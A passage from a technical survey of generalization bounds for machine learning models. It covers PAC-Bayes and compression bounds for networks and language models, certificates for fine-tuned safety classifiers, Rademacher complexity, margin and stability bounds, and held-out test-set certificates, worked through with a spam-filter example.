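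Dziugaite and Roy tested this in 2017 on the networks for handwritten digits whose VC bounds were 22 or more. They started with weights from ordinary training, then adjusted the means and noise levels to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the KL divergence was about 5,100, or roughly 0.01 per weight. The bound on the noisy network's error was 0.161, almost five times its error on test images, which was about 0.034. This was still a meaningful guarantee for a network with 471,000 weights. When they trained the same network on random labels, the bound rose above 1.

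The certificate still shared one fault with the VC bounds. It rose to 0.223 for a larger network, with two layers of 1,200 units, even though that network was more accurate.

Later work mostly returned to description lengths. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) recount in *Bound to Disagree* how Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight bounds in 2022. They trained networks along a few random directions in weight space, rounded the results to a few levels, and used the length of the resulting code to compute the bounds. In 2024 they combined this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), which has no upper limit. They therefore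 mixed a little uniform probability into the model's predictions to keep every token's probability away from zero.

Compression on this scale is necessary because rounding alone leaves far too many bits. A model with a billion weights, rounded to four bits each, takes four billion bits to describe. For losses between 0 and 1, limiting the gap to 0.1 would then require about 140 billion independent examples.

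### Language-model bounds in 2026

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to repeat a model's training instead of describing its weights. The untrained student model and a random seed are known in advance. At each step, the student generates candidate training texts from its current predictions. A stronger teacher model, trained on real data, selects one, and the student trains on it. The description records only which candidate the teacher selected. Anyone with the seed and this record can regenerate the candidates, look up the selected ones and rerun the training to get exactly the same student.

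Encoding a step takes roughly as many bits as the relative entropy between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so it takes few bits when the two nearly agree. The number of weights isn't part of this calculation. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing well, the description takes about one bit per weight. The best earlier bounds for such models relied on rounding the weights to four bits. Qiu and colleagues get tighter bounds than that method would give even if rounding didn't worsen the model's predictions.

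Their bounds also improve as models grow, because the number of bits per weight falls. Larger models even had shorter total descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss. These bounds avoid the fault in Dziugaite and Roy's results, which suggests that part of that fault came from the measure of complexity rather than from the larger networks.

The bound can also track overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model on repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling while its description kept getting longer, and the bound was lowest after about one pass.

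Nobody produces the actual description when using this method, because finding the selected candidates would take time exponential in the relative entropy. The bound requires only that a code of that length exists, and measuring the length takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify models that learned from automatically checked answers. Such a model draws its words at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. They treat the random numbers behind each draw as part of the input, which makes the model a fixed function, so the weighted union bound applies.

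For each of four subject areas, they trained a teacher, Qwen3.5-4B with a standard LoRA correction, and then trained a student to imitate it using a far smaller correction, which they rounded to five levels. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their corrections compressed to about 1/15,000 of the size. The training sets ranged from 439,000 general-knowledge questions to 2.5 million database queries. In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and above that of the original model. Standard LoRA on the same model gave only vacuous bounds. The long search for a good model does not loosen the bound, because the bound depends only on the description of what the search produced.

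The same calculation gives a much weaker guarantee with smaller samples. Suppose someone uses 1,000 labelled examples to choose a 100-token prompt for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000. With equal weights on all such prompts, the limit on the gap is about 0.74. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes this point about uninformative priors and explores more informative ones. A prior that gives more weight to ordinary English than to random strings of tokens would lower the limit for prompts in ordinary English.

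### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) report the most detailed test of description-length bounds so far in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They studied guardrail models, which are language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. A company that adopts one usually has its own definition of unsafe content and a limited number of labelled examples, so it fine-tunes the model a little. Because the guardrail model was fixed before the company's sample was drawn, the description length includes only the fine-tuning.

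Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned each of five guardrail models on four datasets and compared several kinds of correction. The models were Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Standard LoRA trains two thin matrices for every weight matrix in the model. LoRA-XS trains only a small square matrix, of size 2 × 2 or 4 × 4, between fixed factors computed from the original weights. Their own variant, LoRA-GT, trains one to four numbers per layer and shares them across all the matrices in that layer.

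After training, they rounded these numbers, usually to two or four bits, and counted everything needed to reconstruct the correction. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so one two-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. Rounding also requires a scale factor that sets the step size. A separate 16-bit factor for each layer would add 512 bits, for a total of 576. LoRA-GT uses one factor for the whole model, which reduces the total to 80 bits.

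The Seeger–Langford bound was evaluated in an equivalent form with δ = 0.05. The table gives the rounded range of the proportion of wrong safe/unsafe decisions across the five models.

| Dataset | Examples | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-XS | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.961–0.996 | 0.360–0.395 |
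| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.885–0.965 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.315–0.397 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.213–0.243 | 0.169–0.226 |

Standard LoRA has no certificate column because its certificate was 1.000 in every case. On BeaverTails its descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even with 0.8 million bits and 300,567 examples, the Occam bound on the gap between training error and true error is about 0.96, and the certificate adds the training error to that.

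Replacing standard LoRA with LoRA-GT on BeaverTails lowered the certificate from 1.000 to between 0.169 and 0.226, and raised the test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Most of the increase in error was present before rounding, so it comes from training so few parameters. The certificates are less than two percentage points above the test errors, so a better theorem could hardly lower them. Lowering them much further would require a more accurate judge.

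On Egida the certificates are 0.19 to 0.24 above the test errors. An 80-bit description alone accounts for a gap of about 0.19 with 792 examples, but only about 0.01 with 300,567. The sample size also affects how coarsely to round. Rounding to two bits raised the training error by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.004 for four bits. The shorter two-bit description made up for the larger error on the two small datasets but not on the two large ones.

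The size of the guardrail model mattered much less than the size of the correction. On BeaverTails the certificate was 0.174 for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 0.169 for the largest. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. The second loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label, which also penalises overconfident answers. LoRA-GT's Brier certificates on BeaverTails ranged from 0.129 to 0.160.

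A certificate below 1 is non-vacuous but can still be useless. The LoRA-XS certificates on Egida are 0.96 and above, whereas a coin flip has an expected error of 0.5 on a safe/unsafe decision. The certified model can also be much less accurate than an uncertified one. On Aegis, Llama Guard 3 1B had a test error of 0.118 with standard LoRA and 0.282 with LoRA-GT, whose certificate was 0.322. A company would have to value the guarantee highly to accept more than twice as many mistakes.

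The guarantee has two further conditions. The prompts and the model that generates the responses must stay the same after certification, and changing either requires a new calculation on new labelled examples. The guardrail model must also be independent of the certification sample. It can have learned from similar data, which is why small corrections are enough, but it must not have learned from these examples. All four datasets are public, so they could overlap with the models' training data, though Lamb and colleagues write that they know of no overlap. If a guardrail model had already seen the sample, the bound would have to count the model's description, and the certificate would not be valid.

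### Which model the certificate covers

The weighted union bound applies to individual predictors, so Lamb and colleagues' certificates cover the exact judge a company would deploy, provided it deploys the rounded LoRA-GT version. They do not cover the more accurate judge with standard LoRA. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues certify the student but not its teacher, and Zhu and colleagues certify the rounded student. By contrast, Dziugaite and Roy's certificate covers a kind of network that nobody would normally use, which draws new noise for its weights each time it classifies an image.

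Randomness is a problem in some applications. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of a breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient should not get a different answer each time the program runs. One solution is to replace the random draw with a weighted vote of all the predictors. If the vote is wrong on an email, predictors with at least half of the total weight are wrong on it, so a random draw would be wrong with probability at least one half. The vote's true error is therefore at most twice that of the random draw. A certificate of 0.10 for the random predictor becomes 0.20 for the vote, even though voting usually reduces errors in practice.

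Leblanc and Germain tighten this by looking at how the random predictor behaves when the vote is right and when it is wrong. Let a be its average error on examples that the vote gets right, and b its average error on those that the vote gets wrong. Then

error of the vote = (error of the random predictor − a) / (b − a).

Without further information, we know only that a is at least 0 and b is at least 0.5, which gives the factor of two. If we could prove that a is at least 0.05 and b is at least 0.7, a certificate of 0.10 for the random predictor would give about 0.077 for the vote. Their certificates for single classifiers beat those of common alternatives by up to a factor of two, although the better bound sometimes meant accepting a less accurate classifier.

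Bazinet and colleagues go further and certify the original model without changing it. They train a second, simpler model that has a good certificate of its own, and measure how often the two disagree on fresh examples. These examples need no labels. Whenever the original model is wrong, either the simple model is wrong too or the two disagree, so

true error of the original ≤ true error of the simple model + probability that they disagree.

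Suppose the simple filter has a certificate of 0.15 and disagrees with the original on 4% of 10,000 new unlabelled emails. Hoeffding's inequality limits the true disagreement to about 0.052, so the original filter's error is at most about 0.20. Each of the two steps can fail with probability 0.05, so the overall confidence is 90%. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to language models that classify product reviews, and their certificates were much tighter than other computable bounds for the unmodified networks. The method works only when a model simple enough to certify gives nearly the same answers as the original.

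## Measuring complexity on the sample itself

In description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds, the complexity term covers only what the learner chose. Another approach keeps uniform convergence over the whole hypothesis class but measures how rich the class is on the sampled inputs. The blacklists' VC dimension of 1,000 reflects the most varied emails possible. But if each email in the sample contains one vocabulary word, and only 20 different words appear, the blacklists can label the sample in only 2²⁰ ways, because marking any of the other 980 words doesn't change the sample's labels.

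### Fitting coin flips

To measure Rademacher complexity, give each of the n examples a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the predictor whose losses line up best with the signs. The *empirical Rademacher complexity* of the class H on the sample S is the average result over all draws of the signs:

R̂(S) = average over signs of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ × (loss of h on example i) ].

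A class with only one predictor scores 0, because there is no other predictor to choose to match the signs. With losses between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is 1/2. The average of R̂(S) over all samples is the *Rademacher complexity* R, which depends on the unknown distribution.

For a yes/no classifier, the definition reduces to a training experiment. Replace every label with a coin flip, and find the predictor in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the new labels. If its error rate, averaged over the flips, is e, then

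2R̂(S) = 1 − 2e.

Suppose each word in the 20-word sample appears in 500 emails. The best blacklist follows the majority of the coin flips for each word and gets about 48.2% of the flips wrong, so 2R̂(S) is about 0.036. On the hard distribution described earlier, with about ten emails per word, the best blacklist gets just under 38% wrong, and 2R̂(S) is about 0.25.

### Replacing the expected value with the measured one

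*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proved risk bounds based on these quantities. A cleaner version of the proof is in the chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* of the textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* (Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, 2018).

Let Φ(S) be the largest gap of any predictor in the class on the sample S. The proof first bounds the average of Φ over samples, using an argument called symmetrisation. As in the VC proof, we imagine a second sample of n examples. A predictor's true error is its expected error on this second sample, so the average of Φ is at most the average of the largest difference, over the class, between the error on the second sample and the error on the first. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping their i-th examples leaves this average unchanged. We can decide each swap by a coin flip,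 which puts a random sign in front of each pair's difference in loss. Separating the two samples then gives two terms, each equal to R, so the average of Φ is at most 2R.

The second step uses McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of n independent examples that changes by at most 1/n when one example changes. Such a function exceeds its mean by √(ln(1/δ)/2n) or more with probability at most δ. For losses between 0 and 1, Φ meets the condition. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

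gap ≤ 2R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

R is still unknown, but R̂(S) also changes by at most 1/n when one example changes. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies again and limits how far R can lie above R̂(S). If we let each application fail with probability δ/2, we get

gap ≤ 2R̂(S) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

One of the three square roots covers the fluctuation of Φ. The other two cover the error in measuring R, which counts twice because the bound contains 2R. Sefidgaran and Zaidi reserve "data-dependent" for bounds computable from a single sample without knowing the distribution, so only the bound with R̂(S) qualifies by their definition.

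With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, measuring complexity on the sample raises the confidence term by 0.029, from about 0.012 to 0.041. For the sample with 20 words, measuring is well worth this increase, because the bound on the gap is then about 0.08, compared with 0.187 for the finite-class bound. On the hard distribution, the measured bound is about 0.29, so the team would have done better to use the finite-class bound.

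The measurement uses the inputs but not their true labels, so it doesn't avoid the problem shown by the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. If a class can fit any labelling of the sample, e is 0 and the bound on the gap is above 1, however well the trained predictor does on the correct labels.

### Linear predictors

Suppose the filter computes a score w·x from an input vector x, and the class contains every weight vector w of length at most 10. The loss is 1 if the score has the wrong sign, 0 if it has the right sign and is at least 1 in size, and falls linearly in between. This loss lies between 0 and 1, is never below the 0–1 loss, and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than the score does.

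By an inequality of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, a 1-Lipschitz loss can't increase the complexity, so it is enough to bound the complexity of the scores. The weight vector that best fits a given set of signs points along the signed sum Σσᵢxᵢ, and its correlation with the signs is 10/n times the length of that sum. Adding vectors with random signs is like taking a random walk. If every input has length r, the sum has a typical length of r√n, so

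R̂(S) ≤ 10r/√n.

Before the data arrive, the team knows only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. With r = 1 and n = 10,000, R is at most 0.1, and the advance bound on the gap is 0.2 + 0.012, or about 0.21. If the observed inputs all have length 0.1, the measured bound is 0.02 + 0.041, or about 0.06. If they all have length 1, it is 0.2 + 0.041, or about 0.24, which is worse than the advance bound. Measuring gives a tighter bound when the inputs are shorter than about 0.86.

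When the lengths vary, r becomes their root mean square. If 1% of the inputs in a sample have length 1 and the rest have length 0.1, the measured bound is about 0.07. The advance bound stays at 0.21 because it has to hold even if every input has length 1.

### Averages and worst cases

There are two ways to remove the sample from a data-dependent bound. One is to replace the measured quantity with its average over samples, a fixed number that depends on the unknown distribution. The other is to replace it with its largest possible value, which is known in advance. Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* describes penalties based on the VC dimension as conservative upper bounds on the Rademacher penalty.

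The blacklist example shows how much each step can loosen the bound. The coin-flip experiment on the sample with 20 words gave 2R̂(S) ≈ 0.036. A lemma of Pascal Massart bounds this quantity by √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of ways the class can label the sample. Here N = 2²⁰, so the bound is 0.053. If we don't know which words will appear, we have to allow for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and the bound rises to 0.37.

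A bound obtained by replacing a measured value with a worst case is never tighter than the one it came from. But a data-independent bound may be derived differently. The finite-class bound of 0.187 is half of the 0.37 because it applies Hoeffding's inequality directly and avoids the factor of two from symmetrisation. In the Rademacher proof, the data-independent bound comes first. The measured bound adds a correction to it, so the measured bound is looser whenever the sample provides no new information.

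For thresholds on a score, R̂(S) depends only on the order of the scores, so 2R̂(S) is about 0.016 for every sample of 10,000 emails with different scores. Ties can only lower it. A bound of about 0.028 on the gap can therefore be stated for every distribution before seeing the sample, whereas measuring R̂(S) on the sample would give a bound of 0.057.

PAC-Bayes bounds can be converted in the other direction, from data-dependent to data-independent. We saw that replacing the relative entropy on the actual sample with its average worsens the dependence on δ from ln(1/δ) to 1/δ. *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* (2020) derives a family of such relaxations. It starts from the data-dependent bound and uses Markov's inequality to replace the relative entropy on the actual sample with a value set by its m-th moment, multiplied by the m-th root of 1/δ.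 Each step fails with probability at most δ, so the final bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. At δ = 0.001, this root of 1/δ drops from 1,000 for m = 1 to 10 for m = 3, though this helps only if the third moment is not itself very large.

Considering worst cases loosens a bound especially when the class itself depends on the sample, for example if it contains only the networks close to the one that training produced. The obvious way to apply uniform convergence is to take the union of all the classes that samples could produce. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) points out that this union can be so rich that the bound is uninformative.

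Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, shrink the class instead. They imagine a second sample, form every mixture that takes the i-th example from one sample or the other, and keep only the predictors that the algorithm would learn from these mixtures. The average gap is then at most twice this smaller class's average complexity. A bound that holds with high probability needs four times the worst-case complexity, because McDiarmid's inequality doesn't apply to an unstable algorithm, whose output may change completely when one example changes. Neither bound can be computed exactly from the sample alone, since both depend on the imagined second sample.

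In *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) divide the space of possible examples into K cells, chosen so that the trained predictor's loss varies little within each cell. An earlier bound on the gap added to this variation a term of about √(2K ln 2 / n), which is useless when K is large. They replace K with the number of cells that contain at least one training example, but this introduces a factor that grows with ln K. With a million cells, 10,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the old term is about 12. If the examples occupy only 20 cells, the new one is about 0.52. The new term can also be larger than the old one. With 100 cells, all of them occupied, it is 0.86, compared with 0.12 for the old term.

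Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that a known lower bound, which had seemed to rule out any improvement on √K, shows only that some distribution requires √K. They add that the sample can show that the actual distribution is easier.

### Observed margins

The margin of a linear predictor on an example is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. If w has length 1, the margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. Suppose we choose a margin γ in advance and use a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ. This loss is 1/γ times as steep as the score, so for inputs in a ball of radius 1 the Rademacher bound becomes

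true error ≤ share of the sample with margin below γ + 2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, the middle term is 0.02/γ, which is 0.04 for a margin of 0.5 and 0.2 for a margin of 0.1. The second value is the same as for weight vectors of length 10, because multiplying w by ten has the same effect as dividing the required margin by ten.

We don't know before training which margin the data will allow, and picking the best γ afterwards would invalidate the bound. We therefore use the weighted union bound, listing 100 candidate margins from 0.01 to 1 in advance and giving each a failure probability of δ/100. This raises the confidence term from 0.012 to 0.019, but we may then use whichever candidate gives the lowest bound.

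Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues generalised this idea in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998). In Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, the learner fixes a sequence of ever larger classes in advance and balances training error against the size of the class. But whether a predictor separates the examples by a wide margin depends on where the examples are, so a hierarchy ordered by margin can't be fixed before the data arrive. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues proved bounds for hierarchies chosen in response to the data, using a "luckiness" function, such as the margin, to measure how favourable the sample is. The bound is lower for luckier samples and remains valid for unlucky ones.

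Early margin bounds had large constants. They used the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension in which the class must produce every labelling of the points with some room to spare. *Margin Distribution and Soft Margin* (1999) gives the following bound for a predictor that separates all n examples with an observed margin γ:

true error ≤ (2/n)(k log₂(8en/k) log₂(32n) + log₂(8n/δ)),

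where k is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/8. The factor n in the last logarithm pays for not fixing the margin in advance, and with 10,000 examples it adds only about 0.003. The rest is the problem. For linear predictors in a ball of radius 1, the standard limit on k is 64 even at γ = 1, the largest possible margin, and the bound is then about 2.7. The Rademacher bound for the same margin is about 0.04, including the charge for choosing among 100 candidates. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* also improved on the bound of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, by a factor of (log n)² in the number of examples and with much smaller constants.

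Antos, Kégl and colleagues (2002), in *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification*, measured the fat-shattering dimension on the observed inputs instead of using its worst case. For a margin fixed in advance, the gap between the true error and the share of examples below the margin is at most

√((9d + 12.5 ln(8/δ)) ln(32en/d) ln(128n) / n),

where d is the measured dimension at scale γ/8. They tested the saving on combinations of simple one-dimensional functions with limited slope. With 1,000 points spread evenly at random over an interval, the measured dimension was about 20% below the worst case when the functions could be steep relative to the margin. The saving grew as the points became more clustered. If the inputs can be any real number, the worst-case dimension equals n at every margin, so only the measured version can give a useful bound.

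The constants again limit what this achieves. The bound grows roughly with the square root of d, so reducing d by 20% lowers it by only about 10%. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 even if d is 1. Steinwart, in *Which data-dependent bounds are suitable for SVM's?*, found that margin bounds for support vector machines were usually too large at realistic sample sizes. He also found that many of them predict poorly at any sample size when the labels are noisy, contrary to the common defence that they become informative with enough data.

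### The cost of computing the complexity

Rademacher complexity is defined as an average, but Bartlett and Mendelson point out that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough to estimate it. For a yes/no classifier, we can flip n coins once, find the lowest error rate e that any predictor in the class achieves on those labels, and use 1 − 2e in place of 2R̂(S). McDiarmid's inequality also accounts for the randomness of the coin flips, and the confidence term stays at 0.041.

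The lowest error rate is hard to find. For emails that contain several words each, finding the blacklist with the fewest mistakes on arbitrary labels is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Bartlett and Mendelson write that the optimisation is hard for "interesting function classes". A second-best predictor can be good enough in ordinary training, but here it leads to an underestimate of the complexity, and the resulting bound may be false. If the best blacklist gets 40% of the coin flips wrong but an approximate search finds only one that gets 45% wrong, the estimate of the complexity is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

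One way round this is to prove an upper limit on the complexity that is easy to evaluate. For linear predictors, we needed only the lengths of the inputs. Bartlett and Mendelson also show how to bound the complexity of a class built from simpler ones. For example, the class of weighted votes over simple rules has the same Rademacher complexity as the class of simple rules, so one needs to search only the simple rules.

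Antos and colleagues use this for voting methods, where the bound that is easier to compute depends much more strongly on the margin than the one that requires a search over all possible votes. They can compute the fat-shattering dimension of their one-dimensional functions in time proportional to n² times its value. For Lipschitz functions of several variables, computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they use upper and lower limits.

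### Stability on one dataset

Stability bounds avoid this search because they depend on the algorithm instead of the class. Uniform stability is too strict a requirement for neural networks, so Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker define a dataset-specific stability for the observed sample. It is the largest change in loss, on any example, that could result from replacing one example in the sample with any other.

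A small dataset-specific stability value for one sample proves nothing about the distribution. Consider a learner that returns a fixed filter if fewer than 100 of its 10,000 emails contain the word *prize*, and otherwise memorises the sample. On a sample with 50 such emails, replacing any one email leaves the filter unchanged, so the dataset-specific stability is 0. If most samples contain about 150 such emails, the learner usually memorises, and its average generalisation gap may be large.

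Averaging the stability over many samples would give a valid bound on the average gap, but it would require many samples. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker instead adapt a smoothing method from differential privacy, a field that studies how much one person's data can affect a published result. They take the worst stability over all possible samples S*, but discount samples that are far from the observed one:

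B(S) = max over S* of [ stability of S* × exp(−λ × number of examples in which S and S* differ) ].

In the example, 49 replacements lead to a sample with 99 *prize* emails, where one more replacement makes the learner memorise and can change a loss by 1. With λ = 0.01, B(S) is therefore at least exp(−0.49), or about 0.61, which reflects an instability that is not visible on the observed sample alone.

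Replacing one example changes the logarithm of B(S) by at most λ, so McDiarmid's inequality applies once more. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average gap ≤ B(S) × exp(λ√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nλ²/8).

If λ is 1/√n and δ is 0.05, the last factor is about 3.9 for every sample size. In the example the bound is then above 1, as it should be.

To limit B(S), Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use Abstract Gradient Training, which follows training step by step and keeps an interval for each weight, wide enough to contain every value the weight could have if up to k examples were different. From these intervals they calculate how much the loss on any example could vary. One run with k = n covers every possible sample and gives an overall limit M on the variation. Further runs with smaller k tighten the result near the observed sample. The bound is valid for any number of runs.

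The experiments covered small networks, tested on a synthetic two-dimensional problem and on handwritten digits, and small classifiers on top of frozen image and language models. One of these classifiers detects hate speech in tweets from the outputs of Gemma-4-E2B. The training sets had 500 examples, except in the synthetic problem. The bounds were competitive with numerical estimates that carry no guarantee, one of which repeatedly fell below the true gap. For a model trained for 100 steps on 500 examples, calculating the bound with 100 values of k took 2.0 to 3.5 seconds.

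The intervals contain weights that no sample could produce, and this excess grows with network depth and training length. As it grows, the bounds loosen and may become vacuous. Limiting the size of each gradient tightens the bounds, but as Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker note, a smaller bound may mean only that the intervals have become more accurate, not that the model generalises better.

The theorem also limits only the average gap over all samples, so the gap for the trained model can be large even when the average is small. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a bound for the trained model. It multiplies the largest change in loss that replacing the entire sample could cause by 1 + √(2n ln(1/δ)), which is about 56 for 500 examples. They describe this bound as considerably looser.

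The version of the method that averages over test examples, rather than taking the worst possible input, needs a separate validation set to estimate that average. With 1,000 validation examples and 100 values of k, allowing for sampling error alone adds about 0.07 times M to the final bound. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the same 1,000 examples would bound the trained model's own error rate to within 0.04 of the rate measured on them.

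## Setting part of the sample aside for the certificate

Suppose the team trains its spam filter on 8,000 of its 10,000 emails and uses the other 2,000 only to measure the finished filter's error. The filter does not depend on those 2,000 emails, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as it would to a filter written in advance. With m held-out examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ held-out error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

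For m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.027.

This bound is partly data-independent and partly data-dependent. The team can calculate the 0.027 in January, and it holds for every learner. They can't calculate the certificate until June, because they don't know the held-out error until training is over.

A margin of 0.05 requires 600 held-out emails, whereas the finite-class bound for blacklists needed about 139,000 emails for the same margin. But the finite-class bound guarantees that training error will be close to true error, so a team that sees a low training error knows it has a good filter. The held-out bound doesn't guarantee anything about learning. If the labels are coin flips and the learner memorises its 8,000 emails, the held-out error will be about 0.5 and the certificate about 0.53, which is correct but available only after training.

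### Counting the mistakes exactly

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the same fluctuation at every error rate. When the loss is 0 or 1, we can do better, because the number of mistakes that a filter with true error p makes on m emails follows a binomial distribution. If the filter makes k mistakes on the held-out set, the certificate is the largest p for which

Σ (m choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

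The left-hand side is the probability that a filter with true error p makes at most k mistakes. If it makes none, the condition reduces to (1 − p)ᵐ ≥ δ, which gives an upper bound on p of 0.0015 for 2,000 emails.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, also give a simpler and slightly looser version, the Chernoff bound, which works for any loss between 0 and 1:

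kl(held-out error‖true error) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

The table compares the certificates for 2,000 held-out emails and δ = 0.05.

| Held-out error | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.112 |
| 0.50 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.519 |

Bazinet and colleagues note that no bound based on a count of mistakes can be tighter than the binomial form, because the calculation is exact. The binomial margin varies with the count, so the team can no longer quote a single width in January. The team can still write out all 2,001 possible certificates in advance and look up the right one in June.

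### What the held-out emails cost

Setting aside 2,000 of the 10,000 emails for the certificate leaves the learner with fewer examples. In the earlier example with 999 rare words, training on all 10,000 emails gave an expected error of about 1.8%. Training on 8,000 gives about 2.2%, because the sample misses more of the rare words. The team could retrain on all 10,000 after the test, and the new filter would probably be better, but the certificate would apply only to the old one.

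The held-out set also loses its value if the team uses it to make later choices. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and the team tries 1,000 unrelated filters on the same 2,000 held-out emails. Every filter has a true error of 0.5, but the lowest held-out error will probably be about 0.464. Adding 0.027 gives a certificate that the chosen filter's true error is at most 0.491, which is false.

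If the team fixed its 1,000 filters before testing any of them, the union bound accounts for the multiple tests by raising the margin to 0.050. The correction is harder if the team revises the filter after seeing each result. The later filters then depend on the held-out emails, so the union bound has to cover every filter that any sequence of results could have led to.

### Priors trained on part of the sample

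PAC-Bayes theory offers another way to split the data. The KL divergence between posterior and prior is often the largest term in the bound, because a prior chosen without data is a poor guess at where training will end up. A better guess can come from some of the data:

1. Divide the n examples into two parts before training.
2. Train a network on the first part in the ordinary way, and centre the prior on its weights.
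3. Starting from the prior, train the posterior on all n examples.
4. Compute the bound from the m examples in the second part alone, using the posterior's error on them and K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on the second part. Unlike a held-out set, the second part still helps to train the predictor.

The split lowers the KL divergence but leaves fewer examples to divide it by. Suppose a generic prior gives a divergence of 700 on 10,000 emails, and the posterior's error is 2%. K is then about 0.071, and the approximation p̂ + K + √(2p̂K) gives a certificate of about 0.144. If a prior trained on half the emails brings the divergence down to 20, the certificate drops to about 0.041. If it brings the divergence down only to 400, the certificate rises to about 0.159, and the team would have done better not to split the sample. Anyone who tries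 several splits and keeps the best certificate must also divide δ among them.

When the second round of training changes nothing, the divergence is zero and the bound reduces to the Chernoff held-out bound with an extra ln(2√m) term. With 5,000 certifying emails and a 2% error, that term raises the certificate from about 0.025 to 0.030.

It would be natural to think that a prior needs data only because we don't know the distribution. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, showed that data can be necessary even when we do. They studied a version of the bound that is linear in the KL divergence. On average over samples, the best prior that uses no data is the learner's average posterior, and the expected divergence from it is the mutual information I between the sample and the predictor. Setting aside a random n − m of the n examples to train the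 prior gives a bound at least as tight, on average, when

(I′ + ln(1/δ)) / m ≤ (I + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where I′ is the information that remains once we know the examples set aside.

In one constructed problem, letting the prior depend on part of the sample greatly lowers the bound. A linear classifier goes once through 100 training examples with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each input has a few informative coordinates and many that contain only noise. The earliest examples get the largest steps, so their noise dominates the final weights, and no one choosing a prior in advance can predict that noise. The expected bound is provably above 1 even with the ideal data-free prior, but at most about 0.15 with the ideal prior given the first 24 examples.

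The example relies on the steps shrinking, as they often do in real training. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and colleagues obtained an error bound of 11% for noisy networks centred on the weights found by ordinary training. The best previously published bound was 46%.

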